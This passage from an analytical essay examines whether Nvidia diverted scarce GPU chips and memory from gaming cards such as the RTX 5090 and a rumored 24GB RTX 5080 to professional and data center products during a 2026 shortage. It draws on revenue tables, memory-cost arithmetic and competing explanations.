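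The memory in one RTX PRO 6000 would be enough for four 24GB RTX 5080s, which would have to sell for $2,125 each to match its $8,500. Four would bring in at most $6,000 at the $1,400 to $1,500 that July memory prices implied, and almost $12,000 at the rumored $2,999. But they would also need four GB203 chips, with about twice the silicon area of one GB202. The 24GB RTX 5080 was therefore a defensible use of 3GB chips only at a price well above normal, which most of its intended buyers would have refused.

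### Whether Nvidia allots parts by return

The third premise is about how Nvidia makes decisions, which outsiders can't observe. The Information's report that managers put AI chips ahead of the Super cards in December 2025 is the most direct evidence. According to TechPowerUp, industry sources also expected Nvidia to use the wafers freed by cuts to gaming cards for data center chips. (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which TSMC makes many chips at once.)

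Micron has been much more open about a similar choice. Lilly quotes Micron executive Sumit Sadana as saying the company was leaving its Crucial consumer business to improve supply for "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". Nvidia has made no such statement about GeForce. It describes gaming supply as constrained, which would also be true if it were sharing the shortage evenly.

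Nvidia also doesn't allocate parts strictly by highest return. If it did, it would have stopped making gaming cards long ago, because its data center business is so much larger and more profitable. One reason it still makes them is that parts freed from gaming aren't always useful elsewhere. Vera Rubin data center processors use a newer TSMC process than the RTX 50 chips, so Nvidia can't simply switch gaming wafers to Vera Rubin. Those wafers could help with the older B300, but a B300 also needs HBM and special packaging to join that memory to the processor, and both have been bottlenecks. The exception is GB202, the RTX 5090's chip, which can go into an RTX PRO card unchanged. The argument that Nvidia sends parts where they earn the most is therefore strongest for the RTX 5090 and weaker for every other GeForce card.

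Nvidia also has commercial reasons to keep supplying gamers. It needs to keep its board partners in business and protect a brand that took decades to build, and AMD could take any customers it abandons. Many programmers also first used Nvidia's software on a gaming card. For these reasons, Nvidia might cut gaming supply by a fifth even when the return elsewhere is several times higher, which seems closer to what happened than an outright withdrawal.

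### What happened to gaming

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, data centers supplied $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) puts the share at about 93%. Nvidia now reports all other revenue under one heading, Edge Computing, which it introduced in May. On Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said this heading includes PCs, game consoles, workstations, robotics, cars and equipment for mobile networks.

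The figures up to April 2026 come from Nvidia's table of past quarters. The later figures come from Nvidia's results for July and secwatch.observer's summary.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Edge Computing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $26.0 billion | $3.5 billion | 13.4% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 10.2% |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | $5.8 billion | 8.5% |
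| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $6.4 billion | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $7.2 billion | 7.5% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $8.2 billion | 7.1% |

The share has nearly halved in two and a half years, but the revenue itself has more than doubled. Edge Computing grew 42% in the year to October 2026, in the middle of the shortage. The segment includes workstations as well as gaming, and so at least some of the RTX PRO cards. If it covered only gaming, this growth would be a serious problem for the argument. But Edge Computing revenue would also rise if Nvidia moved a GB202 chip from an RTX 5090 to a workstation card. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's latest financial report removes Gaming as a segment* complained in May that outsiders could no longer see whether gaming revenue was falling, just when Nvidia had warned that it might.

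Nvidia last reported separate figures for gaming and professional visualization, the old category for workstation cards, in the quarter from November 2025 to January 2026. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* shows that gaming revenue fell by $538 million from the previous quarter, to $3.7 billion, while professional visualization revenue rose by $561 million, to $1.3 billion. These changes suggest that Nvidia may have been moving parts from gamers to professionals.

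Nvidia gave a more ordinary explanation. It said that shops and distributors had run down their stocks to a normal level after the holidays, and that professionals had bought a lot of cards from the Blackwell generation, which includes the RTX 50 and RTX PRO. Gaming revenue was also 47% higher than a year earlier, when the RTX 50 series was just coming out. But in the same document, eight months before the factory notice, Nvidia told investors that it expected supply constraints to hold gaming back in the next quarter "and beyond".

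According to a later Board Channels post, which TechPowerUp covered on 25 November, Nvidia told its board partners to expect 20% to 30% fewer gaming processors from November 2026 through January 2027. The post was about China, and Faisal notes that it didn't name any models and that Nvidia hadn't confirmed it. Nvidia had reportedly already cut supply by 15% to 20% in January. If both cuts affected the same partners and nothing changed in between, those partners would get 56% to 68% of their original supply.

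Card makers have responded by steering distributors toward the old RTX 3050 and RTX 3060, which need neither of the scarce parts. Samsung makes their processors on an older process, and the cards use GDDR6, the previous type of memory. This suggests that weak demand isn't the only problem, because if it were, card makers would gain little by promoting processors from several years ago.

Some of the decline in gaming cards came from weak demand and would have happened even if Nvidia had shipped every card its partners wanted. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Moves Gaming Segment Under “Edge Computing”*, reported that gaming cards slowed in the quarter to April because of "elevated" memory prices, while workstations drove the growth. PC shipments worldwide fell 20.1% in the third quarter, according to an IDC report covered by Silva, and people who put off buying a PC don't need a graphics card for it. Faisal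 reported that Colorful, a Chinese board partner, raised its November prices to distributors by about $420 for the RTX 5080. An increase that large would put off many buyers even without rationing by Nvidia.

### Silicon in October, memory in November

According to the October rumor, Nvidia would move GB202 chips from the RTX 5090 to RTX PRO cards and replace the 16GB RTX 5080 with a 24GB one. The first change makes sense if large processor chips are scarce. The second makes sense only if there is memory to spare, because each card would need 50% more of it.

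To illustrate how the plan would affect memory, suppose that Nvidia has 1,000 GB202 chips and 4,000 GB203 chips to sell. These numbers are made up.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB202 chips | RTX 5090: 32,000GB | RTX PRO 6000: 96,000GB |
| 4,000 GB203 chips | 16GB RTX 5080: 64,000GB | 24GB RTX 5080: 96,000GB |
| Total memory | 96,000GB | 192,000GB |
| Memory chips | 48,000 of 2GB | 64,000 of 3GB |
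| Cost at July prices | about $1 million | about $4 million |

The plan doubles the memory needed for the same processors, and all of it is the expensive kind. If Nvidia instead stopped making the RTX 5090 without replacing it, the total would stay at 96,000GB, since one RTX 5090 has as much memory as four upgrades from 16GB to 24GB would add. Even then, Nvidia would free up 2GB chips but need to find 3GB ones.

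At list price, the RTX 5090 and the 16GB RTX 5080 both bring in about $62 per gigabyte of memory, compared with $47 for the RTX 5070 Ti and $46 for the RTX 5070. If only memory were short and Nvidia wanted the most gaming revenue from each gigabyte, it would cut the two cheaper cards first. The RTX 5090 and RTX 5080 also bring in almost the same revenue per square millimeter of chip, about $2.65, although flaws waste a larger share of the silicon when chips are large. Nvidia therefore had little reason to prefer the RTX 5080 to the RTX 5090 as a gaming product. The case for dropping the RTX 5090 depends almost entirely on the professional cards that use the same chip.

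The reported cancellation in November over the cost of 3GB chips fits a memory shortage. Nvidia was probably short of both memory and silicon. But a plan that doubles memory use is odd for a company that had warned investors in August that memory prices were "headed even higher into next year". Perhaps the decision about GB202 was real and current, and somebody attached the old idea of a 24GB RTX 5080 to it because the range would need a new top card.

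A memory shortage could also explain why card makers could not order the RTX 5090 kit, which includes both memory and the GB202 processor. MEGAsizeGPU's post mentioned only GB202, and most coverage also treated the processor as the scarce part. It is unclear from the refused orders alone which of the two Nvidia was short of.

### Other explanations

The most plausible alternative explanation for the high prices is that AI buyers were taking the cards after Nvidia had sold them. Silva reports that buyers in countries under US export restrictions were modifying RTX 5090 cards for AI servers. Workshops typically move the processor and memory to a slimmer board and fit a cooler that lets several cards sit side by side. The RTX 5090 suits this because it has nearly the same chip as the RTX PRO 6000 and, at its list price, cost about a quarter as much. Conversions leave fewer cards for gamers even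 if Nvidia makes as many as before. In that case, Nvidia would not be rationing at all, and AI buyers would be outbidding gamers in the shops. This explains the prices and empty shelves well, but not why Nvidia would turn away orders from card makers, unless Nvidia wanted to stop the conversions.

Export rules might have given Nvidia a reason to want that, but they don't forbid it to sell the RTX 5090 in the United States or Europe, and it already has versions for China that comply with them, the RTX 5090 D v2 and the RTX PRO 6000D. If Nvidia had been worried about exports, it would probably have restricted the ordinary RTX 5090 and kept selling the D v2, but the factory notice claimed that both would end.

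Age is a weaker explanation than usual for winding down production, because no successor is close to launch. Nvidia has released a new generation about every two years, and the RTX 50 series will reach that age in January 2027. TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026) relayed several leakers' claims in September, and the Commercial Times reported in November that mass production, planned for the end of 2027, would probably slip as well. If they are right, Nvidia would have been retiring its top gaming card at least a year before it had a replacement. The shortage could have caused the delay, since a new range would compete with data center products for wafers and memory. But new processors often run late for technical reasons, so the delay is weak evidence of rationing.

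Stock clearance could explain why the 16GB RTX 5080 disappeared from Nvidia's shop shortly before a 24GB version was due. Nvidia reportedly brought the 16GB card back after the 24GB version was called off, which suggests that it had at least prepared for a change of model. But companies usually cut prices to clear old stock, and this card's price had doubled. Clearance also can't account for the RTX 5090, which had no rumored replacement with the same chip.

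The leakers may also have been wrong, or have passed on a plan that Nvidia was only considering. That would explain the 24GB card well but the RTX 5090 less well, because the trouble Hartung's contacts had ordering the kit did not depend on anything the leakers had posted.
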